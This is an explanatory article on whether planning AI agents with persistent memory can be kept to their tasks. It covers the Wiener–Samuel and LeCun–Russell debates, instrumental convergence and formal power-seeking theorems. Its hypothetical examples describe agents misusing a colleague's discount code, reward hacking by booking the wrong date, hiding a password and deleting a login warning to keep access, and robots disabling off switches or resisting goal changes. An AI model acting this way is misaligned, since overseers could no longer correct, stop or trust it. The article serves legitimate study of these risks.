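# Controllability and agency: whether planning machines with persistent memory can be kept to their assigned tasks

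## What is the dispute about?

Controllability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can keep a machine to the task they gave it, and can correct or stop it when it strays. The question mainly concerns AI agents, which are programs that can send messages, run code or spend money as well as answer questions. Researchers disagree about what will happen as agents plan further ahead and remember more of what they have done. Some expect such agents to seek resources, access and their own continued operation, almost regardless of the task. Others reply that a machine that only optimises objectives set by people, within limits set by people, cannot develop other goals.

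An assigned task includes the literal request and any limits that the user or developer set or plainly implied. For example, someone who asks for a cheap flight plainly implies that the ticket must not be stolen.

### One agent, one trip

Suppose a traveller in New York tells an agent to get her to Paris for a two o'clock meeting on Tuesday, for at most $1,200. The agent compares itineraries by its objective, the quantity it tries to raise or lower. Here, that is the hours spent travelling plus the expected hours of lateness, and lower is better. The budget is a guardrail, an extra cost or constraint meant to rule out unsafe or forbidden plans however well they score on the objective. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the best-known of those who are not worried about controlling such agents, uses a similar journey as an example in his lectures and in *World Models*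 (LeCun, 2026).

The agent first predicts the results of possible actions, using a world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes such a model as a causal predictor, which computes the state that follows from a given state of the world and an imagined action. The agent runs the model several times to turn a list of bookings into a forecast of where the traveller will be and when. For a cheap ticket through Reykjavik, for example, it might forecast a 30 per cent chance of a missed connection that would make the traveller five hours late, which is an expected delay of 1.5 hours.

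| Itinerary | Total price | Hours travelling | Expected hours late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop on Monday, one hotel night | $1,160 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Overnight through Reykjavik | $640 | 15 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Nonstop on Monday, hotel, private cars | $1,900 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The private cars score best, but the guardrail rules them out, so the agent chooses the plain nonstop, which scores higher than the other remaining option. A system that predicts the results of possible action sequences and uses its objective to pick one is called a planner.

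An agent's horizon is how far ahead it plans, measured in steps or time. This matters even on a short trip. The nonstop fare alone is $980, and an agent that looked only one booking ahead would leave out the hotel night that a Monday arrival makes necessary. As LeCun explains in the conversation with Manyika, detailed predictions become harder the further they reach, so a long plan has to use coarser descriptions, such as "at the airport by nine", and leave the taxi's individual turns for later.

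Next, the agent books the flight, finds that the fare has gone up by $30 since the forecast, and checks that the total still fits. Last, it stores what may be useful again. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores and can use in later steps, sessions or tasks. LeCun lists factual, working, episodic and procedural kinds. In this example, factual memory holds the traveller's passport number, episodic memory holds last spring's missed connection, procedural memory holds how to fill in the airline's booking form, and working memory holds the plan in progress. When she asks for a trip to Lyon next month, the agent starts with all of this and perhaps a saved login.

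### Three ways of going beyond the task

If fares rise until nothing is available under $1,200, an agent that keeps to its task tells the traveller so and waits. The other things an agent might do have different causes, though it is easy to group them all as "going rogue".

The agent might use unauthorised means, which are steps that serve the assigned task but fall outside its limits. The traveller let the agent read her mail to find her dates, but it also finds and applies a discount code that an airline issued to a colleague. She gets to Paris on time and within budget, and may never learn that the agent used the code.

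Or it might be pursuing a proxy goal: something that went with success in training or scoring, and that the agent now pursues in place of what people meant. Suppose its developers had it practise on thousands of simulated bookings and scored each one by whether a confirmation message arrived. In practice, confirmations and good trips nearly always came together. With real fares out of reach, the agent books a $700 ticket for the wrong Tuesday, and the confirmation duly arrives. (When an agent gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.)

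The most alarming possibility is that the agent has a final goal that nobody assigned and carries it from task to task. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps reach some other goal. For example, the agent might copy the traveller's password to a place she never looks at. A week later, asked only to tidy her mailbox, it might delete the airline's warning about the unfamiliar login. Both actions would help the agent keep its access, which serves neither the trip nor the tidying.

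A single act seldom shows which of these explanations is correct. An agent that keeps a card number without permission might need it for the booking, might have learned that storing cards goes with high scores, or might want it for some purpose beyond the trip. Researchers can find out by changing the circumstances. The case for a lasting goal is weak if the agent drops the number as soon as a permitted way to pay appears, and much stronger if it still keeps the number when no task requires it and no score rewards it.

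The two sides often have different cases in mind. Someone who denies that machines can have wills of their own is rejecting the password story, but could consistently accept the discount code. The warning that planners will grab resources may require only the discount code case on a larger scale.

### Where the objective sits

In the trip planner above, the objective is an explicit function. An engineer can find the line of code that adds travelling time to lateness and double the weight on lateness. The planner will use the new function in its search the next time it runs.

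Most agents now in use work differently. They run on language models, programs that first learn to predict text and are then trained to follow instructions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes such an agent as a learned core, which is the model, and an engineered runtime around it. The user's goal arrives as text, and the runtime puts it into a prompt with descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model produces some reasoning and a proposed action. The runtime carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt, and repeats the process until a stopping condition is met. Permissions, memory formats and stopping rules are part of the runtime, and the model can access them only to the extent that the runtime writes them into the prompt.

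"Get me to Paris for under $1,200" is then a sentence in the prompt. Training has shaped how the model responds to such sentences, and the system doesn't need any code that scores itineraries. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also points to a weakness of this arrangement, which is that a seemingly superficial change to the prompt template or the memory format can change what the agent does even though the task is the same.

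"Giving the machine a goal" can mean writing down an explicit objective, which people can get wrong, or training a model by rewarding behaviour and hoping that it learns the right disposition. If an agent has practised only on ordinary booking sites, its record is consistent with having learned either to book trips by ordinary means or to book them by any means available.

LeCun draws a sharper distinction between the two kinds of system, one that is unfavorable to language models. In his Brown University slides, the language-model agent maps a state straight to an action, with no way to predict the effect. Brown University (2026) reports that he told the audience that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. The distinction is less clear in practice, since LeCun grants in the conversation with Manyika that some systems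 have a language model generate many candidates and a second network pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. Still, his argument for safety is about planners with explicit objectives, so it does not automatically extend to the agents that companies sell today.

Those agents have no natural limit on how long they work unattended. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a loop that runs until the runtime's stopping rule ends it, so the length of a run is partly an engineering decision. Errors compound over a long run, which the paper lists among the main liabilities of the design.

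### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The dispute is older than any of these systems. In May 1960, the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put in, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human interference.

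Wiener's main example was a checkers program at IBM. It chose moves by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and it occasionally stopped playing to work out which weights would have best fitted the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines don't have fully effective control over them, even though they chose every factor the machines consider.

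Wiener also argued that even if people could in principle understand and criticise everything a machine does, their criticism would come too late if understanding took longer than the machine's operation. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned war from a war game could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

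Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in September, also in *Science*. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules that the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion.

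Wiener and Samuel were partly arguing about different things. The bottle factory causes trouble without having a will, because it does what its owner specified and the specification is flawed. Samuel's denial that machines have a will therefore doesn't address that case. He also allowed that machines can have subsidiary intentions, which may concede more than he noticed, because an instrumental goal is an intention derived from another one. A planner could derive taking a colleague's discount code from "book the trip" by its own rules, even if the programmer never thought of it. But Wiener also made a claim that went beyond machines that follow instructions literally. He compared the intelligent machine to a clever slave and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Samuel had good reason to object to that claim, since nothing in the checkers program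 supports it.

Samuel kept to his view, with one exception. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports him conceding that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of them. He put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night, and argued that control over such a machine would grow along with the understanding needed to build it. This part of his case has held up worst. The "adaptive" machines that Burck describes, whose connections grow stronger with successful responses, are early forerunners of today's neural networks, and engineers can now train very capable networks without first understanding how the result works. The rest of his case held up better in his lifetime. *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", which was a fair judgement for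 the computers of the intervening twenty years.

### The two positions today

People who worry about control now rely mainly on the instrumental convergence thesis rather than on Wiener's slave analogy. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out, holds that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, among them getting resources and staying in operation. On this view, a capable planner with a long horizon could resist being switched off for the same reason that the trip agent avoids Reykjavik, which is that its plan would otherwise score worse. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, traces the concern from Alan Turing and Wiener to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some people who build AI systems share it. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam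 Altman of OpenAI have both raised the worry that AI may prove uncontrollable, and this has fed a debate about slowing its development.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and now chairs the company AMI Labs, leads the opposing side. He wants agents that choose every action by searching for the one that best meets a task objective under guardrails. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, calls these guardrails "immutable" and expects them to make systems safe by design, without relying on fine-tuning. AMI Labs is building such systems, so he has a commercial stake in the claim, as Amodei and Altman have in theirs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that the opposing argument has done little to change his mind. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blames this year's incidents with rogue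 agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a program while it runs. In Seoul in October, as 박 reports, he called an AI takeover science fiction and added that current AI is not smart enough to control people. That last argument will stop applying if machines keep improving, and LeCun expects them to, having told Manyika that they will one day match humans in every domain. His argument about objectives would still apply, since he says that "we will still be their boss" and that people will go on choosing what the machines work on.

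## Why would a machine with a harmless task seek power?

People who expect trouble from planning machines can accept LeCun's premise that people choose the objective and the machine only optimises it. They argue that optimising is enough to make a machine with a harmless task seek resources, access and its own continuation, which are usually grouped under the loose term "power".

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Bostrom named it instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) and added many qualifications. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wider audience. Russell gave the best-known example, a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

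### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The machine has a goal and picks the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. The goal reaches some way into the future, so what the machine can do later affects whether it succeeds.
3. For most such goals, the machine will do better if it is still running, still has the same goal, and has more money, computing power and knowledge.
4. The machine can work this out and act on it.
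5. Nothing in its objective counts heavily enough against doing so.

If all five are true, the machine will protect itself and gather resources, whatever its goal happens to be.

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that unless its designers were very careful, even this robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He later summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), writing that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play once it is off.

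Omohundro defended the first premise with a theorem from economics. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the theorem, an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in a loop between the three cities. Omohundro expected a machine that could rewrite itself to remove such flaws before anyone took advantage of them.

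Bostrom was more cautious, noting that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent, and saves the effort of fixing them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every capable machine will become a maximiser. A planner like the trip agent is one already, because its engineers built it to pick the best-scoring plan. For an agent that runs on a language model, the first premise is a guess about what training has produced.

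The last premise is easy to overlook, but Omohundro stated it at the start, when he defined "drives" as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His chess robot is dangerous because its objective counts only games won and gives no weight to the life of anyone who tries to unplug it.

Russell's version is shorter and claims more. On a lecture slide, he reasons that the robot must fetch the coffee, that it can't do so if it is dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. In *Human Compatible*, as quoted in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Russell calls disabling the switch a "necessary subgoal" and extends the argument to "more or less" any definite objective. Conitzer stresses the "more or less" because a machine whose goal was to be shut down would be an exception. "Necessary" is too strong, since the robot has to stay on until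 the coffee arrives but can leave the switch alone if nobody is likely to press it. How much disabling the switch improves the robot's chance of success depends on how likely shutdown is and how long the task takes.

### The predicted goals

The first predicted goal is self-preservation. Bostrom argues that an agent can do more for its goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, makes the same point about a robot that is "completely indifferent between life and death". A program need not preserve any particular computer, because a copy elsewhere with the same goal will do just as well. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to replicate and to spread their data over many places.

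A machine also has a reason to keep its goal as it is. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to make the chess robot value checkers too. The robot resists because the change would lead it to play less chess. Bostrom considers keeping its goals more basic than survival for a software agent. Both writers allow exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is worth. This prediction matters for control because changing the objective is one of the main ways people would correct a planner.

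Omohundro also predicted that a machine's objective would affect how it treats its own measure of success. A chess robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its objective is to maximize that number, it can increase it directly without playing chess, which is a simple case of reward hacking. But a false count is useless to a robot whose objective is to win actual games, so it has a reason to protect the register from tampering.

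Self-improvement and better technology are on both writers' lists because an agent spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for as long as it runs. Bostrom notes exceptions here too. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to settle on.

The remaining goal is to acquire resources. The chess robot could use money for books and tutors, and more computing power for its search, and Omohundro thought this would lead it to rob banks and break into computers. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, as long as further checks didn't use up anything it values. If its objective penalized every extra hour of work, it would soon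 stop counting. Bostrom also accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or whose rivals have already taken them.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file a tax return because not filing would interfere with their other plans, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Why the horizon matters

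Suppose a robot fetches coffee in a building where people sometimes switch robots off for reasons unrelated to what the robots are doing. At each step of its work, the robot has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down, after which it never finishes. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. A 10-step errand succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A 500-step job, such as restocking every kitchen in the building, succeeds with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.007.

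The robot can also spend one step disabling its switch. Someone might still switch it off during that step, but nobody can afterwards, so its chance of success is 0.99 however long the task is. To discourage this, the designers subtract 0.2 from the score of any plan that disables the switch.

| Steps in the task | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch | Score with the penalty | Choice with the penalty |
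|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.790 | Leave it alone |
| 24 | 0.786 | 0.990 | 0.790 | Disable it |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.990 | 0.790 | Disable it |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 0.790 | Disable it |

The penalty stops the planner with the 10-step errand from disabling the switch, but not the one with the 500-step job. Both have the same guardrail and the same objective, which gives no value to survival. Before the penalty, disabling the switch is worth about 0.09 to the first planner and 0.98 to the second. The penalty stops being enough once a task reaches 24 steps, or 225 steps if the chance of shutdown were 1 in 1,000 per step.

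Whether the robot interferes with its off switch depends on how far ahead it plans, which may be less than the length of the job. A robot that planned only ten steps at a time would treat each part of the 500-step job like the short errand. It would leave the switch alone, and someone would almost certainly turn it off before it finished. Its developers would then have a reason to make it plan further ahead, although they could also ask people to stop switching robots off at random.

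The example assumes that the planner knows about the switch, can reach it, and counts nothing except success and the penalty. A robot whose world model leaves out the switch cannot plan to disable it. A penalty of 1 would deter this planner at any horizon, because the whole job is never worth more than 1. But if the score went up with every cup delivered, a long enough run would outweigh any fixed penalty. The example also treats shutdown as a chance event. When people press the switch because something has gone wrong, the robot can learn something about what they want, and some designs for corrigible machines rely on this.

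### The 2019 exchange

In September 2019, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the best-known objection in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as primates. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even some highly intelligent animals, such as female orangutans, do not seek dominance.

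LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Russell, Zador and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange. Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a formal model that specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each result and the rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the best solution includes pressing the button, even though the robot has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

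This is a good answer to the point about evolution. If a planner can derive self-protection from its task, it doesn't matter that nobody gave it an instinct for it. LeCun and Zador do refute a different belief, that intelligence brings a wish to rule. Later critics have repeated their argument without addressing Russell's reply. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* objects that the instrumental convergence thesis leans too much on an analogy with living things, but the coffee robot example doesn't depend on one. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it had to maintain. He may be right about caring, but the robot with the 500-step job disables its switch because of a difference between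 two scores, whether or not it cares about anything.

LeCun told Russell that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He also gave five replies that were more specific, some stronger than others.

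The first was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives. That is true of errands, and it is a good argument for giving machines tasks that end. Until then, though, the robot still has that reason, and some jobs, such as keeping a building supplied, have no natural end.

LeCun next replied that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective and add more when they saw unexpected behaviour. A large enough penalty does work in the coffee example. Russell responded that Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time, had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, maximising clicks. LeCun thought this history supported him, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. Both descriptions are fair, but the case can't settle the dispute because a system that ranks posts can't resist correction. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that a capable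 planner has a reason to keep its objective unchanged, adding terms later may be harder than it was at Facebook.

The other two replies were that people could attack a dangerous machine physically, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would always win. Both concern defeating a machine that has already gone wrong, so neither changes the incentive to seek power. Zador made a similar suggestion about "protector robots", and Russell called it terrifying.

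LeCun added that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. That may well be true of animals, but in a planner an instrumental goal is as strong as the difference it makes to the score, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.98 in the coffee example.

Zador questioned whether attacking people would really be the robot's best plan, since people would retaliate. Suppose, in the coffee example, that there is no penalty, but people notice a disabled switch and stop the robot 99 per cent of the time. Disabling the switch would then cut the chance of success on the short errand from 0.90 to about 0.01, so the robot would leave it alone. On the 500-step job, disabling the switch would raise the chance from 0.0066 to 0.0099, so the robot would still do it. Retaliation therefore deters a machine much less if it was likely to fail anyway. Zador also said that an all-powerful robot could protect its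 switch harmlessly, for example with a force field. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

LeCun's other defence was that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then ran without reference to the objective. That was a reasonable description at the time, but it is less reassuring now that agents choose their own steps as they work.

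Bengio thought the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and what they value. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing it and Russell was not. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complained that nobody in the discussion had seen that they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to do it. This criticism is fair, because Russell's toy model proves that a harmless goal can be enough to make a machine seek power, and LeCun's safeguards show that it need not be, but neither shows how often real machines will be like the one in the model. Turner and others later tried to answer part of that question with theorems.

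### Small-scale and large-scale goals

Quanta Magazine also asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, whether an AI model could have a survival instinct. Hinton gave the traditional argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't work like this. Someone asked for a cup of coffee, she said, doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them.

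One explanation for why a person fetching coffee doesn't seek power is that she has other values and little power. Another, which some researchers who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously have also proposed, is that her goal is small in scale, meaning that it applies only within certain limits of time, place and method. She wants to get a coffee in the ordinary way, not to make the probability of getting one as high as possible. She is perfectly competent, but it doesn't occur to her to order from ten cafés to improve the odds. If every café is shut, she comes back without a coffee. A large-scale goal covers long periods and much of the world, and the agent pursues it by whatever means work.

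A machine could be extremely capable and still have only small-scale goals. Suppose developers reward a model for proving theorems, and it never has an opportunity during training to acquire more computers. Like the booking agent that practised only on ordinary sites, it might have learned to do its job by ordinary means or by any means available. Only the second goal would give it a reason to take over a data centre. The scale of a system's goals depends on how people build and train it, so Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* is too general when it describes the goals of all digital systems as narrow and dependent on context.

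This objection is more convincing for language-model agents than for the planners LeCun recommends. A language model may have picked up a sense of what people ordinarily mean by "get a coffee", including the implied limits, whereas a planner with an explicit objective has only the limits engineers write into it.

Goals may also grow in scale. Humans evolved in small groups with local concerns, yet some now make plans for the whole world or for centuries ahead. Developers have a commercial reason to give machines larger goals too. An agent that runs a company for several years must choose its actions by their long-term consequences, and customers will pay more for such an agent than for one that can only fetch coffee.

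## What do the formal results on power-seeking prove?

Russell's coffee robot shows that a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, but not how many other goals would do the same. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) proves that in many environments where people can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to avoid shutdown. Critics mostly accept the proof but dispute whether its claims about "most" reward functions and "optimal" behavior apply to the machines people actually build.

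### Measuring power

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the kind of model that Russell used in his exchange with LeCun. Here, the process has a finite number of states, or situations, and a reward function assigns a number to each one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected reward. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. The agent's effective horizon is about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

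Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they draw many reward functions from some distribution, work out how well an optimal agent could do from s under each one, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from s onwards under the reward function R, and E is the average over the reward functions drawn. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

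Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or go to a junction and from there to the kitchen, the lobby or the workshop, where it will stay forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The off state has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. If the junction led to 99 rooms, its POWER would be 0.99.

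If the robot gives the distant future full weight, only its final state matters. Shutdown is one of four possible end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, avoiding shutdown is optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

A robot with a γ close to 0 looks only one step ahead. It compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing at the junction, and each is equally likely to be higher. For γ between 0 and 1, the chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal is 0.5 + 0.25γ with three rooms and 0.5 + 0.49γ with 99.

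| Discount rate | Effective horizon in steps | Avoiding shutdown is optimal, 3 rooms | Avoiding shutdown is optimal, 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| Close to 1 | Unlimited | 75% | 99% |

The shutdown-hazard example in the previous section lengthened the task while keeping the goal fixed, but the formal results vary the goal. In them, a longer horizon matters more when staying on lets the machine reach more states.

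### The symmetry argument

The theorem doesn't depend on random draws. If a reward function gives 10 for being off, 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the lobby and 0 for the workshop, a far-sighted robot switches itself off. If the 10 is swapped with any other number, the robot avoids shutdown instead. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four states, only 6 give the 10 to the off state.

Turner and colleagues call the set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then at least as many rearrangements in every orbit make the first choice optimal as make the second optimal. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so almost any alternative includes a copy of it.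 In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

The same reasoning applies to any single resting place. According to the paper, these robots also tend not to idle for ever on one particular spot in the middle of a room. The theorem treats shutdown as one more place to stop. Shutdown differs from the spot in that a robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere better.

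An optimal agent does not always head for the state with more POWER. An appendix describes a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The move to the lower-POWER state is optimal twice as often, because the other move is usually a detour.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges several limits. Its theorem covers optimal agents in finite environments that they can observe completely, but most real tasks hide some information and trained agents are rarely optimal. The theorem also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards. The paper only conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, and it says the results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

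### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They describe a decision-maker as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements of its own that lead elsewhere, then among all the rearrangements of any given setting, at least n times as many avoid shutdown as lead to it. For the robot with three rooms, n is 3, which again gives three out of four.

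Very crude procedures can be retargetable. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that always heads for the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

The results also depend on whether the setting controls how the agent values moves or how it values outcomes. Suppose that in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with five basic moves, the player will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the agent picks the move with the highest value, most ways of assigning values to moves will kill the player, since four of the five moves are fatal. If the agent picks by where the player ends up, most settings keep the player alive, because a dead player can't reach most of the game. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are less worrying for agents of the first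 kind, but add that such agents are also less useful.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" predicts that better training methods will be more retargetable, meaning that a change of reward can redirect the agents they train to a wider range of outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early deep-learning method, fails to get out of the first room, so no change of reward can send it to the treasures beyond. Go-Explore, a later method, can explore further, so a new reward can send it somewhere new. The paper suggests that agents in 2022 were safe in this respect only because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes, a protection that weakens as agents become more competent.

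In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) later objected to inferring that training will probably produce a system with some property because most possible systems have it. He includes his own two papers among the counting arguments he considers irrelevant. His counterexample is a neural network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the 100 million possible problems wrong, so counting functions would suggest that the network can't learn to add. In practice, it generalises to problems it has never seen. Turner also argues that reward is a tool for adjusting a network during training, and that a trained network need not pursue reward. He believes he misdirected thousands of hours into proving the theorems.

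This is a strong objection to treating shares of an orbit as probabilities for trained networks. But the essay deliberately excludes systems trained to be autonomous agents, and Turner says he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Most of the agents in this dispute are of that kind.

### Does a random goal favour survival?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine a similar question in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found that a rational agent with random desires is biased towards certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. The agent is somewhat more likely to preserve its desires and to make "choices which afford more choices later on". Gallow found no bias towards survival and would give no better than even odds that the agent makes choices that promote its survival.

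Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers the best reply on survival. An agent that has been destroyed can no longer affect anything, so only one future is open to it. If it survives, it can get much the same future by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Survival is therefore at least as good for almost any goal. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. For example, an agent meant to save electricity might do better switched off than idle. The argument also assumes that surviving has no drawbacks, which would be false if people retaliated against a robot that disabled its off switch.

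Clark replies that random desires are irrelevant, because stopping an agent early makes it less likely to achieve any goal that takes time, however unusual the goal is. Clark accepts that this argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and that the direction alone can't predict behaviour. The reply therefore doesn't resolve Gallow's doubts about the strength of the biases.

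### When does more power predict a choice?

Tarsney replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random under weak assumptions. No outcome is favoured in advance, every ranking of outcomes has some chance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one branch offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the branch is an improvement in every direction, as having more money or computing power might be, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

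Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends, it is useful by definition and the thesis is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents may accept costs or risks to get power. An agent that would gain in every respect from having more power will accept at least a small chance of a bad outcome to get it.

Most real choices, though, open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two buttons. The first button lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth prefers the first button, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome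 and 0 to the rest prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we can't say which button gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice. Tarsney uses an example of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can be predictive in this way.

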